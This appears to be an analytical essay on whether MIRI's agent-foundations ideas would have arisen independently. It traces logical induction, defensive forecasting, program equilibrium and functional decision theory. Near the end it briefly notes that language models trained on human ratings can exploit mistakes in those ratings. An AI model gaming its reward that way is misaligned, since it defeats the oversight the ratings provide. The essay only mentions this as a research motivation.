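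Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004, forty years after his theorem, with a paper on reasoning with limited resources. One of his examples was Marin Mersenne, who believed in the seventeenth century that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. In 1903 a mathematician showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's belief therefore contradicted the rules of multiplication, which he knew.

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) summarizes Gaifman's proposal as giving a reasoner probabilities only for a limited set of sentences, and requiring them to be consistent only with deductions that stay inside the set. If the steps of that long multiplication are outside the set, Mersenne can consistently be 90% sure that the number is prime. Gaifman thus gave limited reasoning a precise standard of consistency, which Hacking had only sketched. The standard does not guarantee that the probabilities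 become more accurate as the set grows, or that they reflect how often similar numbers have turned out to be prime.

### Learning that all ravens are black

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) instead wanted a single system that could both reason logically and learn general laws from examples. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* uses higher-order logic, which is richer than Gaifman's language and close to the way mathematicians normally write.

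Their main example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A reasoner that starts in the obvious way, by treating each raven as a separate coin toss, still gives the next raven only a 50% chance of being black after seeing a million black ones, and it remains certain that a raven of another color exists somewhere. A reasoner can learn the general law only if it gives the law some probability from the beginning.

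Suppose a reasoner gives the law that all ravens are black a probability of 10%, and gives a 20% probability to the first ten ravens all being black. After seeing ten black ravens, it should give the law a probability of 0.1/0.2, or 50%. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that the first *n* ravens are all black falls toward 10% as *n* grows, so the reasoner's confidence in the law approaches 0.1/0.1, or 100%. Hutter and colleagues proved this for any general statement about the natural numbers that starts with a positive probability, and constructed an assignment that gives a positive probability to a very broad class of hypotheses.

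This is a learning guarantee, which the philosophers' proposals lacked. But it depends on the Gaifman condition, and Hutter and colleagues called their example of a reasoning agent "fictitious" because no computer could carry out many of its steps. They left open how to approximate it. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that the problem has no solution in this form, because no program's guesses can converge to an assignment with the properties Hutter and colleagues wanted. Hutter and colleagues' assignment also wouldn't have helped with the digit of π, because it gives every theorem probability 1.

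### Demski's random theories

Demski started from *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. In *prior over assertions*, a post to a small mailing list, Demski (2009) considered using logical theories in place of programs. A theory may turn out to contradict itself long after it has received some weight, but Demski noticed that this does no lasting harm. A program computing the probabilities can withdraw the weight when it finds the contradiction, and it has to do this at most once per theory, so the probabilities still converge.

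The 2012 paper turned this into a definition. A process draws sentences at random, favoring short ones, and discards any that contradict the ones already kept. The sentences kept form a random theory, and a sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in that theory. If the process draws some sentence three times as often as its negation, and nothing else it draws affects either, the sentence has a probability of 3/4, because whichever is drawn first excludes the other.

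Demski proved that the resulting probabilities are coherent and gave a program that approaches them. The program builds many random theories, checks each for contradictions within a time limit that grows each round, and counts how often a sentence appears in them. Until it has enough time to find a sentence's proof, it treats the sentence like one that can be neither proved nor disproved.

Demski's approach did more than the crude list of accepted sentences, because it spread probability over many theories and favored simple ones. But he gave up the Gaifman condition, acknowledging that a general statement's probability need not approach 1 as more of its instances turn out to be true. He also did not claim to have solved the problem of omniscience.

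Demski did this work at the University of Southern California, with funding from the US Army and the Air Force, and had the basic idea four years before the agent foundations program began, which matters for MIRI's credit. He was fairly close to MIRI's circle, since he published at a conference on artificial general intelligence and later became one of MIRI's collaborators. He drew on the logicians fairly indirectly, citing Gaifman's 2004 paper on omniscience but not the 1964 one, and taking his rules for probabilities on sentences from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Brian Weatherson.

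### From Christiano to inductive coherence

Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley and a MIRI research associate, tried to make such a system fast enough to run. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), he proposed a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and updates them on observations. The main difficulty was deciding how far to relax logical consistency without losing useful inferences. Unlike Hacking, Christiano had an explicit algorithm, but Garrabrant and colleagues object to both approaches because relaxing a rule until somebody proves the implication doesn't determine what to believe before then.

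Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, addressed this gap directly. They consider a program that produces a new round of probabilities again and again, and a second, fast program that writes out a list of groups of sentences, one group after another. In every group exactly one sentence is true, and the axioms can prove it, although the proofs may be far too long to find. The first program is *inductively coherent* if, as it moves down the list, the probabilities it gives to each group approach a total of 1. (The full definition has two further, more technical conditions.)

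The digits of π in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on soon take too long to calculate, but a fast program can list the ten possible claims about each digit's value. An inductively coherent program must learn to give those ten claims probabilities that add up to about 1 before it can calculate the digit. Similarly, if a fast program lists only theorems, the inductively coherent program must give them probabilities that approach 1, even if the proofs get longer much too quickly for it to find them. Neither Gaifman's theorem nor convergence in the limit requires either property.

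They also showed that such a program exists, by changing one step in Demski's process. The modified process draws random computer programs instead of random sentences, and treats each program's output as a list of claims. One short program can print an endless list of related claims, so a whole pattern can enter the theory at once.

Inductive coherence still doesn't give the answer of 10%, because it requires the ten probabilities to have the right total but doesn't require the program to divide that total evenly. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied how to divide the total separately, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. Their test concerns a sequence of numbers far too large to write out. By Benford's law, about 30% of these numbers should begin with a 1, and a good reasoner should arrive at that figure. Another MIRI report treated the same issue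 as a prediction problem, in which a program observes many small computations and has to predict large ones. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* paired that report, which dealt with how often similar claims are true, with inductive coherence, which dealt with logical relations between claims. Each had an algorithm, but no single method did both until logical induction later that year.

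*Inductive Coherence* credits Gaifman for its definition of coherence and the theorem about weightings, and Demski for its algorithm. Its new contribution is the requirement on unfinished reasoning.

### Was the academic line heading there?

Logicians were not very active on this subject. The main works after Gaifman's are a 1966 paper by Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, which extended his work to infinitely long sentences, the 1982 paper by Gaifman and Snir, and the paper by Hutter and colleagues three decades later. Hutter and colleagues wrote that many of the ideas in the 1982 paper deserved wider attention than they had received, which suggests that few people were building on it.

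This work was moving toward richer languages and probability assignments that rule out less in advance, which are harder to compute, and not toward an algorithm that learns about mathematics. The best evidence to the contrary is Gaifman and Snir's remark that the more interesting problems might concern assignments a program can calculate for simple sentences. But those problems were still about learning from observations, and in Gaifman and Snir's framework the digit of π had a probability of 0 or 1.

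Philosophers asked the question that MIRI later answered, and a few of them, especially Hacking, had a good idea of what an answer would involve. But they mostly wanted a defensible account of rationality and didn't need a program. Among computer scientists, who did want programs, some studied how to reason from databases that contradict themselves, and in 2015 Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Mark Girolami called for numerical methods that estimate the uncertainty in their own calculations. These projects dealt with particular databases or numerical problems rather than every sentence of arithmetic.

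In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproven mathematical statements and considers traders with limited computing power. The paper shows that the general question could interest someone outside MIRI, but it appeared eleven months after logical induction, so it is weak evidence that the result would have come without MIRI.

For most of the 52 years between Gaifman's theorem and logical induction, nobody was clearly trying to combine Gaifman's kind of probability with a practical learning rule. A logician in 1964 could have written a program whose guesses approach a coherent assignment, but had little reason to care how good the guesses were before they settled. Clear attempts began with Demski's post, seven years before logical induction, and most of the people making them were at MIRI or soon would be.

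## How close had research on forecasting and betting come to logical induction?

By 2005, forecasting researchers already had the argument used to set prices in a logical inductor. They knew how to choose a probability so that nobody can profit by betting against it, as long as the bets change smoothly with the price. They had not applied this to mathematics, where an answer may take centuries to calculate and may settle many other questions at once. Garrabrant and four colleagues did that in 2016, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. MIRI therefore deserves credit for a new and difficult use of an existing argument.

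### Mathematical statements as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30% on some day, it must buy or sell as many shares as people want at 30 cents each.

A slow *deductive process* adds to a list of proved statements. On day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner publishes new prices for statements each day and tries to make them accurate long before the deductive process proves or disproves those statements.

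A *trader* tries to make money from these prices. On day *n* it writes a rule specifying how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell at any given prices. The trader must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to write the rule grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The rule must also be continuous, so that a very small change in prices changes the order only slightly.

The reasoner can't avoid every loss, because some trader will always happen to know a fact that the reasoner doesn't. The criterion therefore forbids only *exploitation*, in which a trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares on a given day by considering every way of labeling sentences true or false that the statements proved so far don't rule out.

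Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If the list shows that at least one of A and B is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader who buys one of each pays 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1.

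A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This requirement is the kind of weaker Dutch book test that Hacking and Eells had wanted.

### How to set prices that no trader can exploit

Setting the right prices is difficult because they depend on the trades, which in turn depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states that its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true, so traders should buy, while at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would stop it from trading.

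A continuous trader's orders change without jumps as the price changes. If it would buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51 cents, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price. If the trader would buy at any price, the reasoner sets the price at $1, and the trader can't profit because a share is worth at most $1. If the trader would sell at any price, the reasoner sets the price at zero.

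With many sentences, the trader's order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the reasoner has to find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues use *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, which implies that any continuous way of moving points within a cube leaves at least one point where it was. They start with a set of prices and add to each the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell. They then lower anything above 1 to 1 and raise anything below 0 to 0. The theorem implies that this procedure leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, if it trades at all.

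A program may not be able to write these prices down exactly, so the algorithm searches for fractions that are close enough. It accepts prices at which the trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which limits the total gain to less than $1.

So far this defeats only one trader. To defeat all of them, the algorithm combines them into a single *trading firm*. It goes through a list of every efficient trader, adding one each day, and runs each with every possible whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the trades of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars by 1/2^(*k*+*b*), so the third trader with a budget of $5 trades at 1/256 of its normal scale. The whole firm can't gain more than $1, and the other traders in it can't lose more than $2 in total. The third trader can therefore win at most $3 at this reduced scale, or 3 × 256 = $768 at its normal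 scale. Every other trader's winnings are limited in the same way, so no trader can exploit the market.

### A trader who knows how often numbers begin with 1

The Benford test shows how this forces a reasoner to learn. About 30.1% of the enormous numbers in the test begin with a 1, and by assumption, no efficient method can predict which ones do.

Suppose a market keeps pricing "this number begins with a 1" at 25 cents. A trader can buy one share whenever the price is 26 cents or below, nothing at 28 cents or above, and a proportionate fraction in between, such as half a share at 27 cents. The trader also never holds more than one share in total on questions that are still open, so it may have to wait a very long time for an answer before buying again.

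After buying 10,000 shares and learning the answers, the trader has spent $2,500 and collected about $3,010. It might lose money at first through bad luck, but about 30.1% of its purchases pay out in the long run, so its losses are limited while its profit grows without limit. The trader exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

In a logical inductor, the price can therefore fall to 26 cents or below only a limited number of times. A similar trader who sells above 34 cents stops the price from staying above that level, and traders with narrower margins force it as close to 30.1 cents as anyone likes. None of these traders can calculate any of the first digits. If an efficient method could pick out numbers that begin with a 1 more often, for example because half of the even-numbered ones did, another trader would profit by buying those sentences, and their prices would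 have to rise.

By the same argument, a logical inductor eventually gives a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a digit far along in π, provided the digits are hard to predict. Gaifman's coherent assignments could not give these probabilities.

### What a logical inductor learns, and how slowly

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, that a program can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that ten more follow. The main results are:

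- The probability of every sentence eventually settles down, and the final probabilities are coherent in Gaifman's sense.
- As inductive coherence requires, the inductor learns to trust theorems that a fast program lists, and to make the probabilities of competing claims add up correctly, before it can find the proofs.
- A sentence that can't be proved or refuted never ends up with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.
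- The inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and generally trusts its future ones. If it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability of more than 95%, it gives the sentence at least about 95% now.

One criterion can rule out so many kinds of mistake because a trader can make money from any mistake it can spot efficiently. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, for example, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without knowing what the sentence is about.

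However, these guarantees all concern the long run. If someone replaced the prices on the first trillion days with nonsense, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The theorems cover only endless series of similar questions, so they guarantee nothing about a particular digit of π.

There is also no general formula for how long a provable sentence takes to reach a given probability, such as 99%. A program that could calculate this could also determine whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do in general.

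The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds prices by trying one set after another. Nor can it focus its computation on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they did not intend logical inductors for practical use, and compared them to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

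### Forecasts that no bettor can beat

Statisticians met a similar problem in weather forecasting. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid described weather for which no forecaster who follows a fixed method can be calibrated. It rains whenever her forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so her low forecasts are too low and her high forecasts are too high.

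Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated by randomizing, for instance between 49% and 51%, as long as the weather doesn't depend on which forecast she ends up choosing. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Foster showed that she doesn't need to randomize if the calibration test treats nearby forecasts, such as 49.9% and 50.1%, as almost the same.

In a 2001 book, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory as a betting game with three players. Forecaster announces a probability, Skeptic bets at the corresponding odds, and Reality decides what happens. Skeptic starts with $1 and can't go into debt, so if Skeptic becomes rich, the forecasts must have been bad. A law of probability then becomes a betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich whenever the law fails.

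In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, changed the order of play. Skeptic now has to announce a continuous betting rule for the round before Forecaster chooses a probability. If *S*(*p*) is the number of shares Skeptic will buy at price *p*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then Skeptic gains

*S*(*p*) × (*y* − *p*)

Forecaster looks for a price at which *S*(*p*) is zero. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster chooses 1, and if Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster chooses 0. In each case Skeptic gains nothing or loses money, whatever Reality does. A logical inductor deals with a single trader and a single sentence in the same way.

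Vovk and colleagues called their theorem very simple, and it wasn't entirely new. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits a general version to Takemura in 2004 and presents it as the counterpart of an older lemma by Leonid Levin about tests of randomness. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extended the method to outcomes with more than two possibilities, using the Schauder-Tikhonov fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) then connected the two ways out of Dawid's trap. It showed that the continuous method can be used to derive randomized forecasts that work against bettors whose bets change abruptly.

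Unlike logical induction, defensive forecasting was practical from the start. Vovk and colleagues tried it on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. Their program found each forecast by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and ten halvings were enough. The forecasts stayed near 50% for the random bits, fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and started to rise again after the ones began.

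### What logical induction adds

The two methods line up closely:

| | Defensive forecasting | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a probability | One event in each round | Any sentence of a formal language, revised every day |
| Who bets | Skeptic, with a continuous rule | Every efficient trader, with continuous rules |
| When the answer arrives | Before the next forecast | After any delay, or never |
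| How the method finds prices | It looks for a price at which Skeptic doesn't bet | It looks for many such prices at once, using Brouwer's theorem |
| Guarantee | Skeptic's money never grows | No efficient trader wins without limit at limited risk |

The same paradox arises in forecasting research and in logical induction. In Dawid's example, it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 50%, and in logical induction, a sentence about its own price is true exactly when that price, which serves as its probability, is below 50%. In both cases the probability approaches 50%, and no test of limited precision can show which side it is on.

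Earlier research had also combined many bettors into one. Vovk and colleagues divided Skeptic's money between strategies that each tested the forecasts for a different fault. Garrabrant and colleagues went further by including every efficiently computable strategy, with budgets to stop the bad ones from bankrupting the combined bettor.

The largest difference is the delay before answers arrive. Suppose one remote digit of π settles the next 10 sentences on a list, another settles the 100 after that, and another the 1,000 after that. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is the right probability for every sentence. But if the block of 1,000 turns out to be true, the great majority of the sentences given 50% so far are true, and the next block of 10,000 may reverse this. The reasoner's record therefore looks terrible most of the time, even though its probabilities were right.

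This can't happen to a defensive forecaster, who would see the first few answers in a block and adjust the forecasts for the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues could therefore prove calibration only if either the proportion of true sentences settles down or the reasoner can learn earlier answers before it assigns a probability to the next sentence. The second condition makes the problem similar to the one Vovk and colleagues had solved.

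Logical induction also has to handle relations between sentences. In the basic forecasting game, Skeptic bets on one event at a time and learns the result immediately. In logical induction, a trader can buy sentences A and B together because one of them must be true, and the definition of exploitation counts the guaranteed payout even if neither is ever proved. This definition had to be new because the older measure of a bettor's success assumes that every bet is eventually settled. Without the new definition, nothing would make the prices become coherent.

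Garrabrant and colleagues don't cite Dawid, Foster and Vohra, Kakade and Foster, Shafer and Vovk, or any work on defensive forecasting. The nearest work they cite is a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, which uses a prediction market as a learning algorithm. They describe their results as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language. So they acknowledge an academic source for treating beliefs as market prices, but not for the argument that keeps traders from exploiting those prices.

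The missing citation doesn't prove that the authors hadn't heard of the work. But the paper's survey of earlier research runs to several pages and covers much more distant subjects, such as fuzzy logic, so they had little reason to leave out closely related work they knew about.

### How Garrabrant found it

Garrabrant's account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, supports this, because it gives a different source for every step. He began in 2013 by asking how to combine different probabilities for the same event. He wanted an agent that could cope when two facts it had thought separate turned out to be logically equivalent.

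That December, Garrabrant described his first proposal to Abram Demski, who he thought was just a smart person at his local meetup for readers of the website LessWrong. Demski replied that it was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own proposal. Garrabrant later wrote that Demski was right, that Demski's proposal was better, and that by luck he had met "almost the only person" who was trying to do the same thing.

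In April 2014 the two of them started the first MIRIx group, although Garrabrant himself had not yet contacted MIRI. They visited the institute in August and talked with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano, including about what probability to give a late digit being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed the Benford test. For about six months the group found no algorithm that passed it. In March 2015 Garrabrant found one, which he considered ugly, and became a MIRI contractor to write it up.

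He now had one algorithm that learned frequencies and another, based on Demski's, whose probabilities became coherent in the limit. His goal for most of the next year was to find a single algorithm that did both. Inductive coherence was a step toward this, and Fallenstein found the first inductively coherent algorithm.

In November 2015 Garrabrant found a cleaner solution to the Benford test using *sleeping experts*, an established machine learning technique for combining advice from experts who may decline to predict on some rounds. He later saw that this solution was close to logical induction, where traders can also stay out of the market. It is the clearest link between his work and academic research on forecasting, and shows that he was drawing on a field closely related to defensive forecasting three months before logical induction was discovered.

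The main insight came in February 2016, while he was walking to work. He noticed that a reasoner who fails the Benford test and one whose probabilities don't become coherent make the same kind of mistake, which is to offer prices that would let a gambler with limited money win without limit. One condition about gamblers would therefore cover both passing the test and becoming coherent.

When Garrabrant told people at the MIRI office, Jessica Taylor was the first to suggest using continuity to show that such prices exist. She took the idea from *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult those same devices. They avoid contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Taylor and Garrabrant proved the same day that a market can have prices that no continuous gambler can exploit, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both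 properties. Most of the work over the next six months was cleaning up the theory.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the classical Dutch book arguments, the best known of which are from the 1930s, a key inspiration for their criterion. Forecasting researchers also start from the idea of testing probabilities by betting, but the two groups seem to have made the later steps independently. If so, MIRI's researchers rediscovered the price-setting argument about 12 years after Takemura.

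### What followed

The same five authors presented a version of the work at a 2017 academic conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. The paper's title, "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience", used the philosophers' name for the problem.

The most substantial successor to logical induction, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), deals with decisions. A logical inductor provides probabilities, but an agent that uses them to maximize expected utility can go wrong, because it gets no evidence about actions it never takes. Garrabrant pointed this out in 2017. The 2023 paper avoids the problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives.

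Their agent faces an endless series of choices. For each choice, many hypotheses recommend an option, promise a reward, and bid in an auction. The agent follows the winning hypothesis's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so those that promise too much run out of money, but small regular allowances let them try again.

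Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a certain 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis recommends the 60 cents and promises 60 cents, which the agent always receives. Another recommends the bet and promises 70 cents, but the bet pays only about 50 cents on average, so this hypothesis loses an average of about 20 cents each time it wins the auction. As long as the digits are too hard to predict, the agent learns to take the 60 cents nearly every time.

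Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the theory to options that refer to the agent itself. In one example, the first option pays 50 cents, and the second pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then want to switch. Their agent learns to take the 50 cents, because the second option never pays when the agent chooses it.

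Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer write that logical induction partly inspired their work, and Demski was at MIRI, so the work descends partly from MIRI's 2016 result. It shows that the result was useful to university researchers, since Oesterheld and Conitzer were both at Carnegie Mellon, but it can't show that anyone would have reached the result independently. No one outside MIRI's circle is known to have done so.

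### How much sooner did logical induction arrive?

These estimates are again editorial judgments. MIRI had no lead on the price-setting argument, because Takemura, Vovk and Shafer had published it by 2005. A reasonable estimate of MIRI's lead on the criterion that applies the argument to mathematics, and on the proof that so many properties follow from that criterion, is 3 to 12 years from September 2016.

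The case for 3 years rests mainly on Demski and Garrabrant, who were both working on the problem before MIRI employed either of them. Demski had started in 2009. They met at a LessWrong meetup, so they would probably have met and kept working together without MIRI. (Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, but the question here excludes MIRI's wider influence.) They might also have found the missing argument by reading, because the literature on sleeping experts is closely related to the literature on calibration.

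Even so, it is hard to put the low end much below 3 years. The Benford test came out of a visit to MIRI, and MIRI paid Garrabrant to work on the problem from 2015. Fallenstein found the first inductively coherent algorithm, and Taylor contributed a lemma in January 2016 and the idea of continuity in February. Without this help, two people working in their spare time would have needed luck to finish by 2019.

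The case for 12 years begins with the price-setting argument, which was in print for 11 years before anyone used it for logic. Forecasting researchers had the method but were not looking for probabilities of mathematical statements, and the philosophers who wanted those probabilities were not looking for an algorithm. If Garrabrant and Demski had worked in other fields, it could easily have taken another decade for someone else to connect the two subjects. Nobody has made the discovery independently since 2016, but that adds little to this case because the answer was already in print.

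## What general reasons are there to think the ideas would, or would not, have come anyway?

Other people would probably have taken up most of MIRI's subjects eventually, because some did so without its help. They were less likely to ask the same precise questions soon, since very few people worked on such questions and most AI researchers showed little interest in them. AI systems can now prove many theorems, which limits how much earlier a proof can have come than it otherwise would have, but someone still has to ask them to prove a particular theorem.

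### Do different people end up with the same questions?

Garrabrant believes that the researchers of MIRI's three eras studied the same subject because agency is a natural topic, not because each group simply inherited it. If people who think hard about reasoning and goals tend to reach the same questions, somebody else would have asked those questions even if MIRI had not existed.

MIRI's own history is only weak evidence that the ideas would have come anyway, because all three groups worked at one institute, which attracted people who already liked its problems. Later researchers also inherited some of those problems. Garrabrant began the overview that became *Embedded Agency* by taking problems MIRI was already working on, mostly from Fallenstein's era, and looking for the reason anyone would care about them.

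Garrabrant considers his research program similar to that of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI. But Wentworth knew MIRI's work, and he and MIRI disagreed about which problem to attack first. MIRI concentrated on agents that reason about themselves, while Wentworth expected self-reference to become much easier once simpler questions about agents were answered. Evidently, people who agree on the subject can spend years on different questions.

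Work by people with no connection to MIRI is a better test of whether the ideas would have come anyway. In the four pairs, these people mostly reached MIRI's methods rather than its questions. Jaques and colleagues kept a network close to its original version to get better melodies. Vovk and colleagues found their price-setting argument while trying to make better forecasts. Neither group was asking how to limit a powerful agent or what to believe about unproved mathematics.

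AI research has also grown a great deal since 2015, which should make rediscovery more likely each year. If an idea's annual chance of being rediscovered starts at 3% and grows by 30% a year as people join the field, rediscovery becomes more likely than not within eight years, compared with 23 years at a constant 3%.

The growth of the field brings an idea sooner only if the newcomers have a use for it. Anyone who trains a language model on human ratings soon needs a way to stop it from exploiting mistakes in those ratings, so growth shortens MIRI's lead on quantilizers and Goodhart's law. It shortens the lead on logical induction much less, because logical induction solves no problem those developers have. Growth may even have slowed such work, because the success of machine learning drew alignment researchers away from the mathematics of hypothetical agents and toward experiments on real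 systems.

### A field of about four people

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2013, Yudkowsky argued that one more person adds little to a rope many others are pulling, but that this was "not a well-tugged rope". His claim fits agent foundations, where MIRI had about four visible researchers in an average year and almost nobody else worked on the same questions. Without MIRI, most of the field would not have existed.

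Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, argued in the same discussion that the wider field of AI safety would not stay small. People such as Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, had considered the risk and thought it was too early to act. Shulman expected them to pay attention once advanced AI looked close. He thought that if a small group could solve the problems in a few decades, a large part of the AI community could probably solve them in a fraction of the time.

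Many more people did enter the field, but most of them chose other problems. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, said that researchers at CHAI were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify human values. He said the reliable-reasoning half of MIRI's agenda, which includes logical uncertainty and decision theory, had few strong supporters among AI researchers. He thought other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect this half than other alignment work. He counted that in its favor, because funding it would make a significant difference if it turned out to be useful.

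Whether academics would have reached the ideas anyway depends partly on why they were not interested. If MIRI's unfamiliar style put them off, they might have welcomed the same questions in an ordinary journal article, and one of them might have written it. If they understood the questions and thought them unpromising, they were unlikely to work on them unprompted.

Dewey thought that AI researchers had mostly understood MIRI's work. As far as he could tell, the academics who reviewed its papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016 generally described the questions and results accurately. He made an exception for decision theory. After speaking to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated MIRI's work on it, he was fairly sure that this work was a significant step forward. He therefore blamed its poor reception among philosophers on social dynamics and poor communication.

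The small size of the field is thus a strong reason to think that logical induction would otherwise have come much later. It is a weak reason to think so for corrigibility, which academics took up within about two years of MIRI's report.

### Are the four ideas typical?

The comparison includes each of the four ideas because academics also developed a closely related one. This selection makes MIRI's ideas as a whole look easier to replace than they are, just as a list of simultaneous discoveries makes independent discovery look more common than it is.

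The comparison leaves out, for example, MIRI's work on trusting a successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the result is safe, and wants to build a successor that works the same way. It has to trust the successor's proofs. But Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that no consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. A simple agent of this kind can therefore fully trust only successors with weaker axioms than its own, so the axioms would weaken with each generation.

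Some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 paper on self-reference was novel and impressive, but few people outside MIRI's circle have worked on the problem of trusting a successor. MIRI's lead there could be very long, but it has been worth little so far because few people have used it.

Two more ideas from MIRI's circle provide a partial check on the four pairs. It is only partial because these two ideas also have known related ideas.

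### Programs that read each other's code

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

In a variant of this game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. If both submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, they get 2 each. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the opponent's program would then defect. The economist R. Preston McAfee described this solution in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz reached it again in 2004 and called it a *program equilibrium*.

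A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy that differs by a single comment, as Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, credited all three predecessors in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and found a way around both difficulties. Their *FairBot* cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. This looks circular when two FairBots meet, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's.

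Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent from fully trusting its successor, helps here. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. It is easy to prove from FairBot's code that two FairBots cooperate if there is a proof that they do. A proof that they cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Vladimir Slepnev, who was not one of the paper's six authors, had already proved this in an unpublished draft.

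Three people described the copy-matching program within 20 years, which is fairly good evidence that others reach simple ideas unaided. But nobody published the proof-based version for 30 years after McAfee's paper, although Löb's theorem was already old by then. Academics have continued to study games between programs that can read each other's code, so the subject would very likely exist without MIRI. For example, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the concept of program equilibrium to test language models in such games.

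### Decisions that somebody else has predicted

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with another box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected the person to take it alone. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking only the closed box, because people who do so get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000.

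Evidential theory does worse in another case. Suppose a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, and so gives up a pleasure without lowering their risk of cancer.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a single rule that does well in both cases. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The predictor's model of the person computes the same function, so if the output is to take one box, the box is very probably full. The lesion doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning, so there is no reason not to smoke. In the *updateless* decision theory that Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in 2009, an agent should also follow the plan that looked best before it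 received any evidence.

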